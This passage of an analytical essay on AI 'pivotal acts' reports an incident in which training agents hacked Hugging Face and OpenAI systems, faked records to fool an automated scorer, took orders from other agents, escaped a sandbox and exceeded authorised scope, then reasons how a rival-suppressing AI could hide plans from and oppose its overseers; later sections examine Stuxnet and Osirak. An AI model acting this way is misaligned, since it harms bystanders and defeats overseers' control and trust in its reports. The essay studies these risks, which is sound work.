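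The agents also took orders from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems and noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and proceeded. One agent with an unusually large computing budget gave out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. OpenAI traces this behaviour to training in which agents learned to cooperate on shared tasks, and then also cooperated on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

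Many agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contain faked results, in which the record shows one command but the agent ran another. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people.

Their evidence on this point has a weakness. There was far too much text for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators wrote that they could not rule out that Sol had misled them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI also limited the dates they could examine. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though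 the investigators say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, most of them modelled on METR's own earlier proposal, and left everything else out of scope. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a commenter found the terms far too restrictive and wanted AI companies to give investigators the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash.

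### Nine days to identify the attacker

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The agents were still active. After losing access to Hugging Face, they had turned to OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. An automated alert that day led OpenAI's staff to the agents' files, which contained Hugging Face credentials.

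OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them in response to the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called this his favourite detail of the incident. OpenAI made the connection between the credentials and the attack on 20 July, nine days after the first break-in, and told the public on 21 July.

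This delay matters if an attempt is exposed. If the target had been a foreign government's data centre, and that government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was responsible, OpenAI would have denied it in good faith and been wrong. A government that understood this would have little reason to believe any operator's denial. Governments could also blame an AI for something it did not do. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that in November 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence could be behind a series of computer outages at companies and the Federal Aviation Administration. Mullin thought the outages were very unlikely to be cyberattacks, and investigators traced them to ordinary technical problems such as a router installation and a software bug.

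OpenAI could have acted sooner. Agents first left messages for each other during training in May, and an internal team noticed late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. The managers who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

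### What followed for OpenAI

OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work on the family of models behind the attack and locked away their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It had overlooked one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. The company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

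OpenAI's new rules require automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training runs and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

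These rules did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run left its isolated environment and used an outside chatbot. According to the State of California, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI then announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

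California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. It wants a court order requiring OpenAI to fix the problem, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation.

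### Whether newer models stay in scope

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September and presented it as much better behaved. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time in one evaluation, while Astra never had. Socket, which sells software security, objected that the launch announcement omitted less flattering results from independent testers, although OpenAI's safety documentation described them.

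*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. Nobody had asked for these supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The environment was simulated, so the attacks could not harm anyone.

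The two sets of figures rank the models in opposite order. They come from different tests, and AISI counted completed attacks, so part of Astra's higher figure may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to exceed its instructions. Completed attacks would still matter to an operator. The disagreement also means that a model with a perfect score for staying in scope on one test may not stay in scope on another.

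Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

### How a small error would act under a mandate to suppress rivals

Suppose an operator gives a far more capable AI the mandate to stop every rival program, and training has left the AI with goals slightly different from the operator's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, AI agents are likely to cheat in ways that harm outsiders when the task is very hard or impossible to do honestly, success depends only on the final result, the agents have many tools, and the scoring ignores harm to others. ExploitGym met these conditions, and a carelessly written mandate would too. Hidden rival programs might make full suppression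 impossible, the AI would need wide powers, and harm to bystanders would count only if the operators had found a way to measure it.

The AI would first have to decide what a rival is. A company training a superhuman model obviously qualifies. A university group with a clever algorithm might, and so might a chip designer, a safety laboratory that studies dangerous models, or the operator's own team if it is building the AI's replacement. Let p be the probability that a project will become dangerous, M the harm done by leaving a dangerous project alone, and W the harm done by shutting down a harmless one. Shutting a project down does less expected harm than leaving it alone when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which means when

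p > W / (W + M)

If missing a dangerous project is 99 times as bad as shutting down a harmless one, the AI should act whenever the probability that a project is dangerous exceeds 1 percent. If the AI gives harm to bystanders only a tenth of the weight that its operators do, its threshold drops to about 0.1 percent, and it also attacks projects between 0.1 and 1 percent, which the operators would have spared. The operators might not notice the difference. If they believe that one missed rival could kill everyone, they will consider a miss far worse than a mistaken shutdown, so even an AI with exactly their values would shut down many harmless projects.

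The same reasoning could turn the AI against its overseers. Pausing the operation gives rivals time to recover, so an AI whose only goal is to stop rivals would see a supervisor who is likely to order a pause as an obstacle. The need for secrecy would make such opposition harder to detect, since the AI would have a legitimate reason to hide its plans from anyone who might leak them, including the operator's own staff. The July agents mostly tried to get around automated checks, such as the scorer and the security scanners that blocked their next step. They had little reason to deceive people because they did not think people were scoring them, but an AI that expected a human to decide whether its mission continued would have a reason to.

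Some of the harm would look like success. In a world with 20 dangerous programs and 5,000 harmless machine learning groups, an AI that found every dangerous program but mistook 1 percent of the harmless groups for rivals would shut down 70 projects, 50 of them wrongly. Its operators would not know how many rivals existed, so they might be more pleased by a report of 70 shutdowns than by one of 20. ExploitGym had a similar flaw, since OpenAI's scorer would have given full marks to any agent that submitted a calculated flag. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which made the model more likely to cheat again.

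The powers such an AI needs would make its mistakes hard to correct. To stop rivals, it must be able to enter well-defended networks and stay there, and the operators' own network may be no better defended. Even OpenAI, which controlled the computers and faced no known resistance, took until 29 July to find the last version of the model it wanted to shut down. A worldwide operation would run many copies on machines the operators do not own. If the copies passed instructions among themselves, as the July agents did, the mandate could change, and the operators might be unable to tell which copy had changed it. If the AI's task was to enforce a permanent ban, such an error could last indefinitely.

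### Whether testing can find such faults

The July agents were not superhuman, had no mandate to suppress anyone, and lost their access within days. They left many traces and, despite their efforts, never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. Their goal was only to get a passing score on a test, and as far as anyone has found, they had no lasting aim that they wanted to protect from correction.

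Some experts regard the episode as an ordinary engineering fault. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who said that the agent did what it was asked to do rather than running amok, and that "its way out of it was to cheat, basically." On this view, the causes were broken tasks, missing safeguards and vague limits, all of which developers can fix.

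The evidence for this view is good. After the incident OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround its public products. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done, so this estimate may be too favourable. UK AISI had a comparable incident in July, when it tested seven models over 122 runs on simulated networks with live access to the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the internet. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use it, which AISI considers a possible cause. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also supports the engineering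 view, because OpenAI found the problem in internal tests before the public had access to the model.

However, a pivotal act would remove several of these remedies. An AI that has to attack rivals cannot run behind filters that block attacks. Monitors that look for hacking would raise constant alarms because the operation itself consists of hacking, so they would have to judge whether each target was legitimate, which a misaligned AI and its operators would disagree about. The July agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits because their instructions named one target, but an instruction to stop all rivals would not specify any.

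Events since July also show how much the engineering approach depends on repeated failure. OpenAI learned about the agents' behaviour when they broke into another company, improved its safeguards, and had another escape in September. Learning from failures is a normal way to make a technology safer, and it works as long as each failure is small enough to survive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

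Both are predictions, and OpenAI's newer safeguards may prove them wrong. But an AI strong enough to stop every rival would be well past the point that worries Amodei, and the first-critical-try argument implies that its developers could not count on surviving a failure and learning from it. They would have to find its faults beforehand in simulations like AISI's, where Astra's results already differ sharply from its results in OpenAI's own tests.

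## Stuxnet: a covert sabotage that worked in part and was found

Governments have already tried to slow a rival's dangerous program by secretly breaking its machines. The best-known attempt is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Jon Lindsay, 2013) calls it the first computer attack known to have caused physical damage across international borders. By most accounts, the worm destroyed some of the plant's equipment and Iran replaced it. Security researchers then found the worm and published detailed analyses of how it worked. An AI sent to wreck rivals' data centres could likewise destroy some equipment that the rivals then replace, and be discovered.

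### How the worm worked and spread

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Uranium enriched to a low concentration fuels power stations, and the same machines can enrich it further for use in a bomb. Iran says its program is purely civilian. The centrifuges run in groups of 164, called cascades, and can break if their speed changes too much.

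Stuxnet searched for the industrial controllers that govern this speed. When it found the right equipment, it changed the speed for less than an hour, waited about a month and did so again, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* They thought the long gaps might mean the attack was meant to cause disruption rather than quick destruction. The worm also recorded the plant's normal readings and played them back to the operators so that they would see nothing wrong, as Roscini (2014) explains in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*.

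The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm had to arrive on a laptop or USB drive, probably with somebody who did not know it was there. An early version, in circulation by 2007, spread only through the project files that engineers share when they program industrial controllers, and nobody recognised it for years. The attackers released later versions in waves between June 2009 and May 2010. These exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about and reached more than 100,000 computers inside and outside Iran. The worm did no physical damage on those computers because it was built to act only on specific equipment, but every extra copy increased the chance that somebody would find it.

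Accounts differ on how the worm spread so far. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that a programming error had let it leave Natanz on an engineer's computer. But each copy logged the machines it had passed through, and the security company Symantec used these logs to trace the infections to a few organisations with a presence in Iran. This suggests that the worm spread from the organisations the attackers were using to get into Natanz. Either way, the attackers had accepted a higher risk of exposure to reach a plant they could not enter directly. An AI that had to disable every rival would face the same trade-off at hundreds of sites, and discovery at any one of them could alert the rest.

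### Discovery and blame

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found the worm while helping a customer in Iran whose computers kept restarting. Its researcher Sergey Ulasen announced the find on a security forum on 12 July. Segal remarks in *Net Politics Book Review* that the notice could easily have gone unnoticed, but other researchers analyzed the code and by the autumn had linked it to Natanz. By then the worm had been active in Iran for more than a year.

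Iran blamed the West for Stuxnet without waiting for proof. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its Atomic Energy Organization, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites. The first detailed public account came 18 months later, when Sanger reported that the worm belonged to a secret program called Olympic Games, which the United States had begun in 2006 with Israel's help and President Obama had expanded. Neither government has officially admitted this. In 2014 Roscini, a lawyer, still called the evidence of state responsibility "at best circumstantial".

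Iran's reaction suggests that a lack of proof may not protect the people behind an AI operation. If only a few of a government's enemies have the skill and motive, it can settle on a culprit long before a court could and retaliate on that belief.

### What the worm destroyed

Most accounts put the damage at about 1,000 centrifuges. The figure comes from Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, who used the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed, its most until then. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. The institute inferred that about 1,000 of these had broken and been replaced.

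Iranian officials admitted to less. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad spoke of problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while Salehi claimed that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

The evidence that the worm caused the losses is indirect. Up to 10 percent of Iran's centrifuges failed each year without sabotage. The damaged section may have held badly made machines, and the institute could not confirm that Natanz used the type of electrical equipment the worm was built to find. But a 10 percent failure rate would mean about 870 centrifuges a year, and Iran seems to have lost more than that within a few months, mostly in one section and soon after the attackers released the first of the later versions. The worm is the most likely cause, though nobody outside Iran has shown it.

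Even if the attackers destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, that was less than 12 percent of those at the plant. Albright and colleagues wrote that Stuxnet failed if the attackers aimed to destroy all the centrifuges, but that it may have succeeded for a while if they aimed to do limited damage without being noticed.

Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges broke, and it stayed at the higher level afterwards. In November 2009, at most 24 cascades, containing fewer than half of the installed centrifuges, were enriching uranium, so the loss fell largely on spare capacity. The operators also seem to have replaced broken machines first in the cascades that were producing. *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (Warrick 2011) described hundreds of new centrifuges arriving even though sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear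 equipment.

Iran's enrichment figures show no lasting setback from Stuxnet. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and that the number of operating centrifuges also kept growing. In November 2010, however, the IAEA reported a halt to enrichment at Natanz, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet had caused it. Production was also well below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve, so the plant might have produced more without the attack.

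### How much time it bought

Estimates of the delay range from nothing to several years. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA in the operation's early years, estimated two to three years, according to *Strategic Cyber Effects*. But Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University concluded in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that Stuxnet set Iran back by less than three months and probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran.

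Estimates of the delay differ mostly because they use different comparisons. The long estimates compare Iran's program with the one it might have built without the attack, which nobody can observe, and they come from people who served in the governments that ordered it. The short estimates rest on inspectors' counts, which anyone can check but which don't show how fast Iran meant to expand its program.

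The formula for burned chips gives a rough check on how long Stuxnet delayed Iran. If Iran's capacity had been growing by half every year, losing 1,000 of 8,692 centrifuges would have set it back about three and a half months. This is only an illustration, since Iran's growth was uneven, but a delay of years would require growth so slow that it would hardly fit the records. The same formula gives much shorter delays for AI. Destroying the same share of rivals' chips would delay them by about seven weeks if their effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and by about two weeks if it grew 20-fold.

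A delay of a few months can matter if the attacker can use the time. Some defenders of the operation credit it with keeping Israel from bombing Natanz while the United States pursued sanctions and talks, which led to an interim agreement with Iran in November 2013. They may be right, but Iran's stockpile kept growing until the agreement, and it is hard to tell how much the worm, the sanctions and the threat of bombing each contributed.

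### Whether it helped Iran

Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, gave the most sceptical reading of the same inspection data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She conceded that Iran's program might have grown faster without the worm, but she saw no setback in the records.

She went further and argued that the attack was a net benefit to Iran, if Iran wanted a bomb. It exposed weaknesses in the plant that Iran might never have noticed, and it made the Iranians more careful, so later attacks would be harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* paraphrases her as saying that Iran "progressed quietly" while the attack led other governments to believe that the program had suffered a serious blow. She also argued that the attack came too early, because Iran was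 not about to build a weapon in 2009 or 2010. If the attackers had waited until Iran started to make weapons-grade uranium, even a short delay could have given other countries time to act.

The point about timing is the hardest to answer, because a secret method of attack loses much of its value once the target knows about it, and the attackers used theirs to gain a few months that they did not urgently need. The claim that the world relaxed is weaker. The UN Security Council imposed new sanctions in June 2010, and the United States and the European Union tightened theirs in 2012, which suggests that governments still saw a problem.

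Iran's new caution did not keep saboteurs out for good. In April 2021 a blackout struck Natanz, and Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* quotes Albright's suspicion that the sudden loss of power had destroyed centrifuges. The evidence therefore supports Barzashka's doubt about the damage from Stuxnet better than her claim that it was a net benefit to Iran. But Stuxnet was far from ending the conflict over Iran's nuclear program, since saboteurs attacked the same plant again eleven years later and open military strikes followed in 2025.

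Lindsay thinks Stuxnet is evidence that cyberattacks favour the strong, although many officials believed they favour the weak because they are cheap and anonymous and defence is hard. He argues that only powerful states could have managed Stuxnet, and that the difficulty of turning code into a weapon leaves defenders better placed than people assume. In his exchange with Kello, *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), he points to the $300 million that the Bush administration reportedly authorised for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, which excludes the agencies and expertise already in place. Iran had neglected simple precautions such as changing default passwords.

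He also argues that secrecy limited how much the attackers could do. They designed the worm to wear the plant down instead of wrecking it, and he infers that they feared getting caught. Sudden mass destruction would have alerted Iran at once. This limit is a problem for a pivotal act meant to stop every rival, which must do most of its damage before anyone reacts and cannot rely on slow, deniable faults to achieve that.

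Lucas Kello, who wrote the other half of the exchange, thinks sceptics underrate how much such weapons can affect relations between states even when the physical harm is small. The years after 2010 are a fair test of his view.

### What Iran did next

Stuxnet probably sped up an expansion of Iran's cyber forces that had already begun. Iran set up a cyber defence command in late 2010, soon after the worm was discovered, and a Supreme Council of Cyberspace under its top leaders in 2012. The timing suggests that Stuxnet was one of the reasons. But a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army had hijacked Twitter's website in December 2009, half a year before the worm was found, and the mass protests of summer 2009 had given the government another reason to want control of the internet.

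In August 2012, malware known as Shamoon erased the data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. American officials blamed Iran. The attack may have been Iran's response to Stuxnet, as people often say, but the best document on the subject suggests a closer model. In an April 2013 briefing note, which The Intercept published two years later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) observed that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack in April 2012 and that Iran had shown it could learn from what others did. Shamoon wiped office computers and left the oil wells running, so it took little from Stuxnet's technique.

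The evidence is better for the attacks on American banks. Between late 2011 and 2013, hackers repeatedly flooded the websites of 46 financial companies with traffic, so that customers could not reach their accounts. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians, alleging that they had worked for firms acting on behalf of the Revolutionary Guards. The hackers had claimed to be protesting against an anti-Islamic video, but according to the NSA note, intercepted communications indicated that the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. This links the campaign against the program to harm to outsiders, though the evidence comes from one side and "Western activities" may include sanctions as well as sabotage.

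An essay on the defence website War on the Rocks warns against confident claims that cyber operations do or do not cause blowback, because what is easy to measure is a poor guide to what governments fear. A more limited conclusion seems safe in Iran's case: it struck back at the banks and the oil company, which were easier to reach than its attackers and had no part in the decision to sabotage Natanz.

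### What others learned from the code

The attackers could not take Stuxnet back. It had infected more than 100,000 computers, and researchers published analyses of the worm, which had taken a skilled team over a year to build. Within weeks of its discovery, criminals were using one of the Windows flaws it exploited to spread ordinary malware. Two related spying programs, Duqu and Flame, were found in 2011 and 2012, but they probably came from the same governments, so they are evidence of a larger campaign rather than imitation.

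The part that broke centrifuges was much less useful to others because it was built for one arrangement of equipment. An attacker who wanted to damage a power station would have had to start again. Reuters reported in 2015 that even the United States had failed to get a version of the worm into North Korea's nuclear program, because it could not reach the core machines. The hackers who cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015 used other tools.

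It is harder to say who got the idea from Stuxnet. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, a 2015 opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, claims that the United States set off a cyber arms race. But Lewis's *In Defense of Stuxnet* (2012) argues that militaries had been using cyberattacks since the 1990s, and Dunn Cavelty (2017) finds that the way people talk about the threat has changed little since the late 1990s. Segal's *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet* says that experts had long predicted that code could cause physical damage and had shown it in controlled tests. In 2007 an American laboratory wrecked a large generator this way as a demonstration.

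Stuxnet taught specialists little about what was possible in principle, but it showed that a state would carry out such an attack in peacetime on another state's most closely guarded plant. *Stuxnet, revisited (again)*, a 2025 article, argues that the operation still shapes what people expect cyberattacks to achieve in a conflict. If that is right, the example Stuxnet set had more effect than the damage it caused.

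### What an exposed AI operation would teach rivals

Suppose engineers at a rival laboratory discover that an AI has been secretly corrupting their training runs and damaging their cooling systems. They would learn that somebody has an AI capable of this and is willing to use it. Any government that heard of the sabotage could no longer treat a pivotal act as a theory from internet forums, and would have to plan for another attempt.

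They would also learn roughly how it was done, and might capture the AI itself. Stuxnet had to work inside a network with no outside connection, so its makers had to build everything it needed into the worm. Likewise, if an AI had to work inside an isolated data centre without outside instructions, the attackers would have to send in a working copy of the model. A rival who captured that copy would then have the system that was meant to keep it behind. Sending a smaller model would reduce this risk but also limit what the AI could do. Stuxnet's makers did not face this danger, because the worm was no help in enriching uranium.

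Defence would be the cheapest response. Lindsay notes that after Stuxnet was discovered, security researchers around the world gave Iran free expertise and software patches. Victims of an AI attack could expect similar help, and they would have reason to disconnect their machines, spread them out and stop reporting their locations. This would make a second attempt harder, even for an operator with better intentions than the first.

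The other response is to strike first. Let q be the probability that another attempt comes and succeeds, L the loss the rival would suffer from it, and C the cost of attacking the operator beforehand. Striking first looks worthwhile when

q > C / L

For Iran in 2010, C was enormous, since openly attacking the United States would have meant a war it could not win, while L was the loss of some centrifuges. Iran therefore had good reason to limit its retaliation to banks and an oil company. This fits Lindsay's argument that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, meaning that the stronger side can still punish a serious response. After an exposed AI operation, a rival that expects to be permanently disarmed, or ruled by somebody else's AI, has a far larger L, and if it has nuclear weapons it may be able to threaten enough damage to lower C. If L were 20 times C, a 5 percent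 chance of another attempt would be enough to justify retaliating. Discovery also raises q, the only one of the three numbers that the exposed operator can try to lower. To do so, it would have to convince a government it has just attacked that it will not attack again.

### Where the comparison fails

People wrote Stuxnet for one kind of plant, and it could do only what they had programmed it to do. It could not decide that a university was a rival or resist a recall, so it offers no evidence about misaligned AI. Its spread beyond Natanz was the closest thing to a loss of control, and that was harmless because the worm sabotaged only the equipment it was written to target. An AI that used its own judgment would lack that safeguard.

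Stuxnet's target was also much easier than the whole world's AI industry. Natanz was a single plant, and the attackers could study it for years. Software can also make centrifuges tear themselves apart, but it seldom destroys a chip. These differences suggest that an AI using similar methods against the AI industry would do worse than Stuxnet.

A superhuman AI might not use similar methods. Slayton attributes most of the cost of Stuxnet to skilled labour and intelligence gathering. An AI that could do the work of thousands of experts would remove much of the labour cost, but the cost of gathering intelligence would be harder to reduce. Much of what an attacker needs to know about a plant is in its engineers' heads and never reaches a computer, which is why Slayton thinks such attacks need human spies. An AI could learn some of it by persuading or bribing the engineers, or by reasoning from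 the physics, but how much is an open question.

The attackers could also try again, which a pivotal act is not supposed to allow. They replaced the early version of the worm with a second, put out several releases of the second, and continued the campaign after each disappointing result. Lindsay, in a talk at the Hertie School, has since described Stuxnet as one part of two decades of such campaigns, which describes how states use sabotage better than a single decisive blow does. The attackers could be patient because Iran was years away from a weapon and could not use its centrifuges to build better centrifuges. But a rival AI developer that survived the first attack could use its own AI to defend itself and catch up.

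## Iraq after the Osirak bombing: suppressed programs that become secret

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, Iraq let international inspectors confirm that the reactor was in ruins and built a much larger nuclear program without their knowledge. Iran, by contrast, replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke at a plant that inspectors kept visiting. An operation against rival AI programs could have the same result as the Osirak bombing if it shuts down the known laboratories and the work resumes in secret.

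### What Osirak could have produced

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase a step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives in France in April 1979, and they may have murdered engineers who worked for Iraq. Two years later, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started running.

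Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made in a year. The CIA's was about 1 kilogram, the Iraqis' own about 2, the French 4 and the Israeli 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so making enough for one bomb would have taken between eight months and five years. Someone would probably have noticed, because French technicians worked at the site every day and diverting that much plutonium would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up extra fuel, which France supplied and could stop supplying.

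Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) is a history of Iraq's nuclear program based on new Iraqi sources. In a policy brief on the same research, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she writes that Iraq meant Osirak to teach its scientists what they would need to know if Iraq later acquired a better reactor that inspectors did not monitor, and never meant it to make plutonium for weapons.

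### The program that replaced it

Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in detention since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Saddam told him to build a bomb in secret. Some in the regime wanted to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq accepted inspections, but Jafar argued that leaving would reveal what Iraq intended and that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories, hide sources of heat from satellites and put up walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing.

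The new program enriched uranium instead of making plutonium. Its engineers worked on several methods, including centrifuges like Iran's and electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to separate the two forms of uranium. The United States had used magnets for its first bomb and then dropped the method. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* notes that commentators dismissed it as outdated, although the details had been public for decades. Outsiders were not looking for this method, and inspectors found the factory built for it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Davis and Kay (1992) estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

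Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced that program onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq wasted a great deal of effort, yet after ten years it was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

Her claim that no weapons program existed before the raid is open to dispute. Reiter reports that Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, and he thinks dating the program from the raid is an overstatement. But his source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who left Iraq and whose reliability is disputed. Iranians.Global quotes Braut-Hegghammer's article as calling the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized", which could be true even if Saddam gave the order.

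### Four hundred scientists and seven thousand

Many accounts measure the raid's effect by the program's growth from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. During a debate about bombing Iran, *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak* (Scoblete, 2012) quoted the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, who was quoting Reiter. Reiter cites Jafar's memoir and a CNN interview with Hamza, *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003), in which Hamza gives all four numbers from memory.

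Hamza is a weak source for these figures. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who also defected, called him a professional liar. David Albright, who had written an article with him, came to think he exaggerated his experiences, although a former CIA director defended Hamza. Hamza had also told an audience in 2000 that the program began with 500 technicians and $500 million.

The later figures have better support. Davis and Kay, who took part in the UN inspections, put the program at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, with $5 billion to $10 billion spent on equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991. They published these figures a decade before Hamza's interview, so he may have been repeating them. The smaller, earlier figures rest on Iraqi recollection. The two cost figures also aren't directly comparable, because the $400 million was spent on a reactor and its associated plants, while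 the $10 billion covers an entire decade. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief uses none of the four numbers. The program grew a great deal after the raid, but the 17-fold increase in scientists is a rough guess. Braut-Hegghammer also found the program grossly inefficient, so the size of its staff is a poor measure of its progress.

### The case that the raid delayed a bomb

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett made the most careful case in 2004. He argued that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, where it faced supply and engineering problems it could not solve in time, and that the money spent on enrichment might otherwise have gone into secret plutonium reactors.

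In August 1981 the State Department also judged that the bombing had temporarily set Iraq back by limiting its access to material and technical help, but might have increased its interest in a weapon, according to an assessment quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA called the raid a significant setback that had probably left Iraq's long-range ambitions unchanged.

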